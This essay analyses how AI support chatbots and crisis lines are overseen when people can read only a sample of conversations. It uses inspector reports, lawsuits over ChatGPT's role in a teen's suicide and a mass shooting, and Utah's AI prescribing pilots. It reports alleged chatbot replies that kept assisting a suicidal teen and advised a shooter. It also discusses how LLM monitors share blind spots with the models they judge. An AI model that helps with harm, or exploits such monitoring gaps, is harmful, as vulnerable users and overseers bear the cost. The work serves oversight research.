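A support service could run a more direct test by giving the same at-risk transcripts to two groups of reviewers and telling only one group that software had found no risk. If that group caught 60% of cases and the other caught 80%, about 80 transcripts would usually be enough to detect the difference. The service would have to take the transcripts from at-risk cases it already knew about, since a random sample would contain too few.

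Hiding the software's assessment until reviewers have recorded their own has little downside when the aim is to measure the service. It would be harder to justify when a reviewer is trying to reach a user in danger, because that reviewer needs to know which transcript to open first and which message triggered the alert.

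## Investigations of missed escalations

In the studies of reviewers, clinicians were always given a conversation to review. When someone dies after contacting a support service, investigators sometimes find that no reviewer saw the conversation, or that people read it and did too little. Investigators work backwards from a death, so they can often identify the step where the review system failed. They can't tell how often that step fails, because they don't examine conversations that went just as badly but didn't end in a death.

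### A text exchange that the crisis line had not kept

One night in early 2021, a veteran in their thirties texted the Veterans Crisis Line at 10.14 p.m. and a responder replied. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *A Patient's Suicide Following Veterans Crisis Line Mismanagement* (2023), the veteran sent a last message at 11.02 and the responder sent a final one at 11.29. The autopsy put the time of death at 11.40.

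The patient had told the responder about a plan for suicide and had the means at hand. Shortly before 10.50, the patient admitted to not having been "entirely honest" and described something that one of the line's own reviewers and outside experts later read as a suicide attempt made during the conversation. The responder did not ask about it. In an interview, the responder didn't recall the message and thought it probably referred to something from before the patient made contact.

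The inspectors found other warning signs the responder had not followed up. The patient wrote about wanting to get drunk, but the responder told the inspectors that alcohol had not come up. The patient also offered to let the responder speak to a relative in the house. The responder never contacted the relative and told the inspectors that "we don't involve" family members, which contradicted the line's guidance. The responder suggested moving away from the means of suicide but never confirmed that the patient had done so.

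When the patient stopped replying, the responder kept texting for 27 minutes and then closed the conversation. The line's guidance allowed responders to end a text session after 15 minutes of silence, so closing it was correct if the patient was not in imminent danger. The inspectors would have expected the responder to switch to the phone. According to the recorded times, a call during those 27 minutes would have come before the death, although nobody can know whether it would have prevented it.

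Asynchronous review of this conversation was very unlikely to have saved the patient. The message about the apparent attempt came about 50 minutes before the death, so even a review completed within an hour, OpenAI's target for its Trusted Contact alerts, might have been too late. Earlier reviews of the same responder's work might have made a difference.

### A monitor whom nobody monitored

The responder's regular job was silent monitoring of colleagues, but since January 2019 this person had also answered contacts on overtime. Nobody had monitored any of those contacts by early February 2022, when the inspectors asked for the records. The line's director of quality and training told the inspectors that the line had no process for monitoring staff who answered contacts on overtime.

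If the line had applied its usual goal to this responder, monitors would have reviewed about 40 contacts before the patient's text. They would almost certainly have missed the fatal exchange, but might have noticed a habit such as never involving relatives. The responder had six years' experience and now assessed colleagues, so the line presumably had little reason to worry and may have overlooked the gap in reviews more easily.

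Monitors also could not review past text conversations. The line launched its text service in November 2011, and more than ten years later it still had no way to keep the messages. Leaders began work on a system for keeping them in July 2019. In May 2022 they told the inspectors that, starting the following month, responders would copy and paste text conversations into the record until the line had a longer-term solution.

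Leaders therefore had only the responder's notes, which described a safety plan in which a relative would put the means of suicide out of the patient's reach and the patient would go to bed. The inspectors concluded that these inaccurate notes may have led leaders to believe the responder had dealt with the danger and look no further. The director of quality and training wrote to the responder, "I have confidence that the Veteran couldn't have received better."

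The director sent that message before the inspectors had obtained the conversation. A relative then gave them screenshots of 80 messages, and the inspectors passed the text to the line. Two senior staff reviewed it, and both rated the responder's risk assessment as unsuccessful at identifying and addressing the patient's plan and intent. They knew by then that the patient had died, which can make a mistake look more obvious than it was. But the difference between the notes and the messages didn't depend on hindsight, because the patient had never confirmed going indoors or involving the relative.

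The missing messages also delayed the investigation. According to a February 2021 briefing, the line would carry out a root cause analysis, a formal inquiry into what went wrong and why. Leaders then decided they had too little information to proceed, and did not start the analysis until the inspectors became involved almost 11 months later. VA's under secretary for health said the line had "independently determined" to do it, but the inspectors rejected that account.

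A complaint could have prompted a review sooner. Ten days after the death, another relative called the line, said that nobody had tried to help the patient, and asked for a follow-up. The responder reported the death and noted the complaint, but did not fill in a complaint form. Leaders read both documents, but nobody called the relative back.

The inspectors discovered the case by chance, while reading the patient's health record for a different inspection. About a month before they interviewed the responder, the director of quality and training advised the responder by instant message to "only answer the question asked – don't volunteer anything extra." The responder also repeated to the inspectors a false detail about the patient's medical history from the director's messages. The inspectors concluded that this contact may have made the responder less candid. VA accepted all 14 of their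 recommendations, which covered keeping texts, overseeing everyone who answers contacts and considering whether to tell the family what had gone wrong.

### An earlier caller and another set of inaccurate notes

The same inspectors, at the VA Office of Inspector General, had published a report on a similar failure a few months before the patient's death. *Deficiencies in the Veterans Crisis Line Response to a Veteran Caller* (2020) concerns a veteran who phoned the crisis line at about 4.30 a.m. on 4 July 2018 and died later that day. The medical examiner could not establish the caller's intent and classified the manner of death as undetermined, so it may not have been a suicide.

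The caller was intoxicated and described being in immediate danger. The first responder recorded a "moderate to low" risk and a completed safety plan. An hour later the caller phoned again and told a second responder something that the responder acknowledged should have prompted an emergency rescue. The caller hung up after about five minutes. The second responder tried four times to call back and consulted a supervisor, but neither sent help, because the first responder's notes described an assessment and a safety plan.

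This line recorded its phone calls, so the inspectors could hear what the caller had said. They found that the first responder had documented it inaccurately and that neither responder had completed an adequate safety plan. The supervisor had made the decision from the notes. The inspectors could not identify the supervisor because the line had kept too little documentation of the consultation.

They also gave five outside experts on crisis lines a description of a similar call. Four recommended a rescue and the other gave no opinion. This is a fairer test than asking people to judge a call they know ended in a death, provided the experts didn't recognise the case.

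The inspectors determined that neither responder would have met the threshold at which the line's quality staff referred responders to a supervisor. By January 2020, that threshold was failing the same critical item in three of six consecutive routine reviews. Someone who fails an item one time in five has only about a 10% chance of failing it three or more times in a given run of six, which takes about 15 weeks at the line's usual pace. The inspectors criticised the rule because it covered only consecutive reviews, not patterns over a longer period.

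This weakens the argument that monitoring would have prevented the 2021 death. Monitoring might have exposed that responder's habits, but they could still have continued under the rule for acting on scores. Monitoring of chats and texts was also still a pilot in October 2019, eight years after the text service began.

The line learned of the caller's death within about two weeks, and a senior manager asked for a root cause analysis, but the staff member responsible overlooked it. The line completed the analysis in October 2019, after the inspectors had asked about the death. By January 2020 it was developing a tracking system to prevent this from recurring, but a year later the root cause analysis of the patient's text exchange also stalled.

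### Adam Raine's flagged messages

Government inspectors can demand recordings and interview staff. Most details about deaths linked to chatbots come from lawsuits, in which each side selects the evidence that helps it.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. The *First Amended Complaint*, from their law firm Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, and that the flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

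| Messages in the parents' complaint | Number alleged |
|---|---:|
| Flagged for self-harm content | 377 |
| Flagged with more than 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flagged with more than 90% confidence | 23 |

Fortune (2025) repeated the count of 377. The complaint says that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations or flagged messages for human review, but chose not to when they involved suicide or self-harm.

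If the counts are right, a reader who opened a random 1% of flagged messages would have had a 98% chance of seeing at least one of Adam's 377. Reading a random 10% of the highest-confidence flags would have given a 91% chance of seeing at least one of his 23. But a reader who saw only one message might have taken it for a passing remark. The increase in his weekly totals was more alarming, and a reader would have seen it only if the system grouped flags by user.

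The meaning of "flagged" is less clear here. The complaint refers to scores from OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. If the lawyers scored the messages after Adam's death, the counts show what OpenAI's software could detect, which may differ from what it detected at the time. If the scores are from live monitoring, the software might have produced them without alerting anyone.

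A press investigation makes the second possibility plausible. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while some users were having disturbing conversations, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

The complaint also alleges that the software failed to flag an image Adam uploaded on the day he died, scoring it at 0% for self-harm risk even though months of earlier messages explained it. ChatGPT's reply allegedly showed that the model had recognised his intent, yet it kept assisting him. In the audit of Ash, the chatbot usually gave crisis resources when the separate classifier had missed something, whereas Adam's parents allege that both safeguards failed at once in his case.

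OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The company argued that his full chat history supported its position.

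Both sides' figures could be correct, since software could have flagged 377 messages while the chatbot told Adam to seek help more than 100 times. An audit that counts any display of crisis resources as a success, as the Ash audit did, might have approved many of those conversations. But by the hundredth time, it should have been clear that telling him to seek help wasn't enough. The counts can't establish whether OpenAI is legally responsible.

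The complaint quotes OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published on the day the parents sued, as acknowledging that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It also cites OpenAI's tests involving self-harm instructions, in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% with single prompts but 73.5% over several turns. His parents infer that OpenAI had tested the model almost entirely on single prompts, though the second test may also have been harder in other ways.

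### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

In one case, people at OpenAI read what the software had flagged. In February 2026, according to police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

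The software screened for misuse, and the reviewers assessed a threat to other people. The case therefore differs from a suicidal user's conversation with a support chatbot, but the review steps were much the same.

OpenAI has confirmed the main events. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it identified the account through "automated tools and human investigations". Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026) gives that threshold as an "imminent and credible risk". OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

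Accounts of the internal decision differ. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it. In a lawsuit filed in September, the government of British Columbia makes the more serious claim that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). If that is true, more careful reviewers would not have changed the decision. No court had tested the claim when the province sued.

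The word "imminent" matters in either version. It suits a decision about whether to send police immediately. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who applied the rule correctly in June could have concluded that the danger was not imminent. A rule like this will tend to exclude people moving slowly towards violence or suicide.

But a lower threshold could send police to more people who are only writing fiction or venting anger, and those visits can harm them. That risk is easy to forget given the outcome of this case. Judging whether OpenAI's threshold was unreasonable would require knowing how many similar accounts its reviewers saw and how many of those users later hurt someone.

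The ban may also have made the user harder to follow. Weichel reports that she opened a second account. A company that bans a user may lose sight of someone it has just judged dangerous. A ban also does nothing about the chatbot's replies. In *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, Follman (2026) has since reported parts of the conversations, including ChatGPT's advice to "be clever about it".

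OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to give the province the chat history. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman. OpenAI has asked the US court to dismiss dozens of them, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. In reply to the province's suit, OpenAI said it remained committed to working with governments and police.

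### Where each case failed

The table sorts these failures by the step at which review broke down. Some cases appear more than once.

| Step that failed | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | The crisis line kept no copy of the 2021 text exchange | Inspectors' finding |
| Not sampled | Nobody monitored the 2021 responder's contacts for three years | Inspectors' finding |
| Not flagged | Software scored Adam Raine's last image at 0% for self-harm | Parents' allegation |
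| Flagged but not read | OpenAI did not send Adam's 377 flagged messages for human review | Parents' allegation |
| Flagged but not read | The line knew of the 2018 caller's death but overlooked the internal review | Inspectors' finding |
| Read but not acted on | Leaders read about the 2021 relative's complaint and nobody called back | Inspectors' finding |
| Read but not acted on | OpenAI staff reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account and did not tell police | Company's statement |

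A higher sampling rate would have directly addressed only the second row. It could not have recovered texts that the line had deleted or never stored, and it would not have changed OpenAI's threshold for calling the police. Keeping the texts would have helped with several steps, because monitors could have scored them later and leaders could have checked the responder's notes.

An early failure can also hide a later one. If nobody read Adam's flagged messages, we can't tell whether a reader would have acted on them. The Tumbler Ridge case gives reason for doubt, since OpenAI's staff read and discussed those conversations but made no referral. The 2021 responder at the crisis line also read the patient's most alarming message as it arrived.

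The number of cases in each row doesn't measure how common each failure is, because some kinds come to light much more easily than others. The patient's relative still had the text messages. Adam's parents found his conversations by searching his devices, and according to the complaint, ChatGPT's part in his death would otherwise have stayed hidden. If a family can't unlock a phone, or never thinks to look, a death that followed a missed escalation may never be connected to the service. By contrast, a documented decision not to call the police leaves witnesses and records that journalists can find.

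### What the services have changed

The Veterans Crisis Line's current policy is to review contacts after a suicide or other serious incident. This should prevent delays like those in both cases the inspectors investigated, provided its staff learn of the death.

OpenAI's changes affect several steps in the table. In its August 2025 post, the company said it sent conversations to a small team of human reviewers when it detected users planning to harm others, while ChatGPT directed users who expressed suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 line. Its Trusted Contact feature has since added human review for some self-harm alerts, but only for adults, so it alone would not have covered Adam.

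The volume of conversations still limits what share of them people can read. Based on 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) raises the estimate of those showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent to more than 1.35 million. Ten minutes of reading per user would take 225,000 hours a week, or more than 5,600 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

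Software can do part of this work by improving the replies. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's safety summaries improved safe responses by 52% in tests about harming others, a larger gain than in its tests on suicide and self-harm. The company found no meaningful change in users' preferences in everyday chats.

OpenAI also changed its rules on contacting the police. About two weeks after the shooting, it said that changes it had already made would have sent the account's content to law enforcement, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). Judging the new rules also requires knowing how many other people they would report and how many of those people are dangerous, because it is easy to write a rule that catches a case whose outcome is known.

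OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which relies on the company's own post. OpenAI also plans to intervene earlier and automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, possibly by ending the chat. It gave no breakdown of the referrals, so outsiders can't tell how many were justified. They also can't tell how many accounts OpenAI's reviewers read and decided not to refer, as once happened with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account.

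## What this means for overseeing AI when humans read only a fraction

AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems that produce more work, or harder work, than people can check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it as an open problem for tasks where judging the system's work properly takes too many resources to do every time. In support conversations, the problem is mostly volume, because a psychologist can follow one transcript but not hundreds of thousands.

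A common proposal is to have software read every transcript and people check some of them. Grow Therapy reviews its coach this way. The proposal doesn't specify which transcripts people should read, and that choice greatly affects what they find.

### Spending 500 reviews a week

Suppose a chatbot service has 100,000 conversations a week and mishandles 30 of them. An LLM judge reads them all and flags 2,000, including 27 of the 30. Clinicians have time to review 500, which takes about 83 hours at ten minutes each.

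| How clinicians choose the 500 | Mishandled conversations found per week, on average |
|---|---:|
| At random from all 100,000 | 0.15 |
| At random from the 2,000 flagged | 6.75 |
| 400 flagged and 100 unflagged | 5.4 |

Clinicians who read a random sample of all conversations would find no failures in about six weeks out of seven. If they read only flagged conversations, they would find 45 times as many failures, but the service would learn nothing about the three that the judge missed.

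The mixed plan finds about 70 fewer failures a year than reading only flagged conversations. In exchange, clinicians read 5,200 unflagged conversations a year, and there is an 85% chance that none of these is mishandled. If they find no failures in that sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 57 unflagged failures a week. At that limit, a judge that catches 27 failures a week would have a sensitivity of 32%, whereas its true sensitivity in this example is 90%. Lowering the limit to three a week would take about 98,000 reviews without finding a failure, or nearly 19 years at this pace.

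The 100 reviews are better at detecting a breakdown. Suppose an update stops the judge from recognising a common fault, so that 1% of unflagged conversations are now mishandled. The clinicians have a 63% chance of seeing an example in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks, while clinicians who read only flagged conversations might never see one.

A service can also focus some of its reviews of unflagged conversations on those more likely to be misses. Suppose a second, more easily triggered judge picks out 5,000 of the 98,000 unflagged conversations, including two of the three misses. If clinicians used their 100 weekly reviews on that group, they would find about two misses a year, compared with 0.16 from sampling all the unflagged conversations. They would still need to review some of the other 93,000 at random, because both judges might fail to flag the same kind of case.

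### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

Services also want to know how often a problem occurs. The judge's count covers every conversation but includes its mistakes, and the more trustworthy human labels exist for only a few. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the two by using the human labels to estimate the judge's average error, then correcting the overall count accordingly.

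Let N be the number of conversations the judge has labelled and n the number in a random sample that people have also labelled. Write f for the judge's label and Y for the human label, with 1 meaning the problem is present and 0 meaning it is absent. The estimated rate is

(average of f over all N) + (average of Y − f over the n that people checked)

Suppose the coach takes the user's side too readily in 20% of conversations. The judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 22% of all conversations. People who review a random sample of 500 will find, on average, that the judge's rate is two percentage points too high, and they can subtract this from 22% to get 20%.

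The corrected estimate is more precise than one based on the human labels alone. When N is very large, its variance is roughly the variance of Y − f divided by n, compared with the variance of Y divided by n for human labels alone. In this example, the correction shrinks the 95% margin of error from 3.5 percentage points to 2.1. Getting the same precision without it would take about 1,340 human labels instead of 500.

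This method can work even if the judge is inaccurate, but the human sample has to be random, or drawn with known probabilities that the formula can take into account. The sample also has to come from the same period and the same version of the chatbot as the conversations the judge labelled. The service can't tune the judge on the same labels it uses for the correction without extra precautions. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so if clinicians miss four in ten failures, it will reproduce their undercount.

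For very rare failures, the basic formula can be less accurate than using human labels alone. In the service with 30 failures a week, 1,973 of the judge's 2,000 flags are false alarms. A random sample of 500 conversations contains about ten flagged ones, give or take three. Each false alarm in the sample subtracts 200 from the estimated weekly total, so chance moves the estimate by about 600. With human labels alone, the typical error would be about 77. If the sample happened to contain 13 flags, all false, the corrected estimate would be minus 600 failures.

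*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) reduces this problem by giving the judge's labels a weight, which can be close to zero when they are of little use. With the best weight in this example, the 500 human labels give about as precise an estimate as 506 would without the judge. But the service has to estimate the weight from its sample, and 86% of samples of 500 contain no failures. The standard calculation would then give a failure rate of zero with no margin of error. The rule of three better reflects the uncertainty, giving an upper limit of 600 failures a week.

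Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately avoids most of the noise from false alarms, because the service already knows how many flags there are. But the estimate of missed cases is still uncertain, because each mishandled conversation that clinicians find among the 100 unflagged ones they review in a week adds 980 to that week's estimate.

### Whether AI help makes reviewers better

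Software can also help people during the review, by highlighting a passage, supplying evidence or generating an argument that a reply was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested such help with people checking the factual accuracy of AI output. An AI assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They relied on it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

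The equivalent in a review queue would be to highlight Owen's remark about the dog and an earlier message that explains it, without adding a risk level. The psychologist would still have to decide what the remark meant.

Another approach gives the reviewer two opposing arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 after reading either a debate between two AI systems or advice from one. Debate improved accuracy by 10% compared with a single adviser. The benefit was 15.2% for people who began with mainstream views and 4.7% for sceptics. Participants judged a claim they were given, which is easier than noticing an unflagged warning sign in a long transcript.

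The strongest evidence for using software to divide up human reading comes from breast screening. A Swedish trial randomised more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which software scored the scans first. Most of the scored scans then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds those diagnosed between screenings.

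| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers. The later diagnoses show that the lighter reading did not leave more cancers for women to discover afterwards. Under 1% of the women had cancer, so the result is encouraging for other searches where the target is rare.

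But every scan in the trial was seen by at least one radiologist. In the example with 500 reviews, more than 99% of the conversations go unread. The trial also had later diagnoses from which to count missed cancers, and most support services have nothing comparable.

Reviewers who regularly use software to help them may get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had started using software to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real and applies to transcripts, clinicians who get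 used to highlighted passages could become worse at reading the unflagged sample, which has no highlights.

The order of reading may also matter in court. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes experiments in which people acted as jurors in cases against radiologists. About 75% sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. In another experiment, participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed, but not if they learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A reviewer worried about being sued therefore has a reason to follow a flag even when it looks wrong. Recording an independent judgement first offers some protection, but it takes longer.

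### Utah's schedule of full checks, then samples

Some rules set the amount of human review by how many decisions an AI system has already made. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs temporary agreements that set aside particular state rules while a company tests a product. Its agreement with Doctronic, a health AI company, covers renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written for any of about 190 drugs, including antidepressants. A renewal differs from a support conversation, but in both cases a service has to decide when it can stop checking every case.

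The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases.

| Cases | Share that physicians review | Timing |
|---|---:|---|
| First 250 patients | 100% | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | 100% | Afterwards |
| All later renewals | 5% to 10% a month | Afterwards |

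An LLM judge is also meant to review every patient interaction. The final phase therefore has software reading everything and people checking some of it, as in the common proposal. (In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the second phase involves a 10% sample, but the agreement requires physicians to review all 1,000 cases.)

The state has since made the first step stricter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250, and the office still has to approve the move. Under the old rule, a long run of blood pressure renewals could have ended advance checks on antidepressant renewals, even if physicians had reviewed very few of them. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the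 agreement, advancing all of them takes at least 2,250 prescriptions.

A similar agreement with Legion Health covers only psychiatric maintenance drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Reviews then move to monthly random samples. If the system detects suicidality or signs of mania, it must pass the patient to a clinician immediately, so those patients don't have to wait for a later review.

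These thresholds are fairly good at stopping a system that physicians often disagree with. If the true disagreement rate is 3%, the system has about a 13% chance of passing the first stage. At 1.5%, it has about a 7% chance of passing the second. The thresholds are less informative about rare, serious errors. Even if physicians find no dangerous renewals among all 1,250 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about one in 400.

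Passing also depends on how the company counts agreement. In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious.

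A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare explains that counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the agreement figure from 91% to 97%. If nobody rechecks the renewals that the first physician approved, this procedure can raise the figure but not lower it. The second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, well below the 91% approval rate across all recommended renewals, so the first physician's doubts were probably more than random differences of opinion. Both physicians had doubts about roughly 3% of the recommended renewals.

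A fairer comparison would show how often two physicians disagree when they independently read the same cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* now expects companies to publish the AI's disagreement rate beside such a baseline. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. But Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the state has begun an independent evaluation.

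The small number of renewals limits what reviewers could detect in the final phase. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data that Doctronic reported to the state, in which the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, or fewer than 67 a month. Reviewing 5% to 10% of them would mean reading about three to seven a month. If reviewers found no serious errors in a year, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 4% to 8%. Until the service grows, a minimum number of reviews would be more useful than a percentage.

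About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. Physicians were still authorising every prescription at that point, so the record provides little evidence about how safe the system would be with sampled review.

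In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in designs like this becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The state has nevertheless expanded the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

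A November 2026 draft of legislation from the same office uses a stricter standard for what it calls "meaningful review". According to Nonalgorithmic, a licensed clinician would have to assess the particular output before it reached the patient, and be able to change or reject it. Checking a sample would not count, nor would checking afterwards or review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time. Systems that act without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's.

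The draft would stop a company from presenting sampled checks as a clinician's review of each patient's care, but it doesn't forbid sampling. A wellbeing chatbot that doesn't diagnose, treat or prescribe might fall outside these rules.

Any schedule that reduces review as experience accumulates depends on later cases resembling earlier ones. Doctronic promises in its proposal to regularly update its clinical guidelines and safety settings, and Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor quoted in TechTarget, warns that companies may make significant changes after approval with less scrutiny. If an update could change the AI's decisions, the count of fully reviewed cases should restart from zero for the affected medicines.

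### When the judge and the chatbot share a blind spot

An LLM judge may misread the same remarks that the chatbot misread, which is a serious objection to relying on LLM judges. The judge and the chatbot may be versions of the same model, or different models trained on much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more closely correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

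*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem, that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Neither paper studied suicide risk in support conversations, but both give reason to doubt that a judge's mistakes are independent of the chatbot's.

In the example with 30 failures a week, suppose engineers measured the judge's 90% sensitivity on invented conversations, but it catches only half of the conversations that the real chatbot mishandles. It would then flag 15 failures a week instead of 27, and clinicians reading 400 of its 2,000 flags would find about three, down from 5.4. The company could mistake this drop for an improvement in the chatbot. The other 15 failures each week would go unflagged, and a year of 100 random checks a week would have a 45% chance of finding none of them.

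The Ash audit found that separate systems don't always fail together. A judge also has some advantages over a chatbot built on the same model, because it can read the end of a conversation before assessing the beginning and only has to answer a direct question about risk, without keeping the user engaged. But the audit gives little information about cases that both the chatbot and the judge missed.

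Using a judge from another company may reduce shared blind spots, but the findings on correlated errors suggest it won't eliminate them. A service can test for them by giving the judge real transcripts that came to light in some other way, such as through a complaint, a therapist's report or a death. If the judge misses many of these, its published sensitivity is too high. Because these cases aren't a random sample, they can reveal a blind spot but can't show how common it is. For that, the service also needs clinicians to review a random sample of unflagged conversations, and those reviews accumulate slowly.

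### When the review comes too late

The other objection is that delayed review can't rescue anyone, which is often true for the person in the transcript. The veteran who texted the crisis line in 2021 died within an hour, so reviewing weekly samples could not have helped.

Delayed review can still protect later users. Suppose the chatbot has a fault that affects ten people a week, and the judge flags all ten conversations. Clinicians who read 400 of the 2,000 flagged conversations have an 89% chance of seeing at least one of the ten in the first week. If engineers fix the fault a month later, the chatbot will have mishandled about 50 conversations, compared with more than 500 if the fault had lasted a full year.

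The reply is much weaker if the judge doesn't flag the fault. Clinicians read about one unflagged conversation in 980, so on average about 980 people would experience the fault before a clinician read an example. If it affected ten people a week, that would take nearly two years. Clinicians would find a more common fault sooner, but it would affect about the same number of people first.

Sampling can help improve a service, but someone in danger tonight depends on the chatbot's reply, the live classifier and the people who receive urgent alerts. Faster review, as at Cerebral, helps only with flagged conversations. A service that funds fast reviews and random sampling from the same budget will be tempted to cut the sample, because an urgent alert concerns an identifiable person.

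### From support conversations to other AI work

The same arithmetic applies to any AI system whose serious failures are rare. A company that checks 500 of 100,000 customer emails, code changes or financial decisions has the same chance of finding at least one of 30 bad ones as clinicians who review the same share of conversations. The company also needs to sample unflagged work. Its reviewers may also tire of false alarms or defer to a machine's verdict, though the size of these effects will differ between fields.

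Support conversations can be harder to oversee than other work because a chatbot's reply to someone in distress has to arrive within seconds and can't be taken back once the person has read it. A software company can run automatic tests on every code change and hold the change until someone approves it, and a pharmacy can wait for a physician to authorise a renewal. Failures in code also leave more evidence. If a program crashes, its records may show which change caused it, whereas a user who stops writing to a chatbot may have recovered, lost interest or died.

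In other ways, support conversations are easier to review. A psychologist can read most transcripts and form an opinion in minutes, whereas a reviewer may need days to check a long scientific analysis and may not know enough to find the error. More reading time won't make up for missing knowledge, so results about sampling rates have little bearing on this problem. Methods such as debate aim to help with it, but the COVID-19 experiment tested people on claims they could largely follow.

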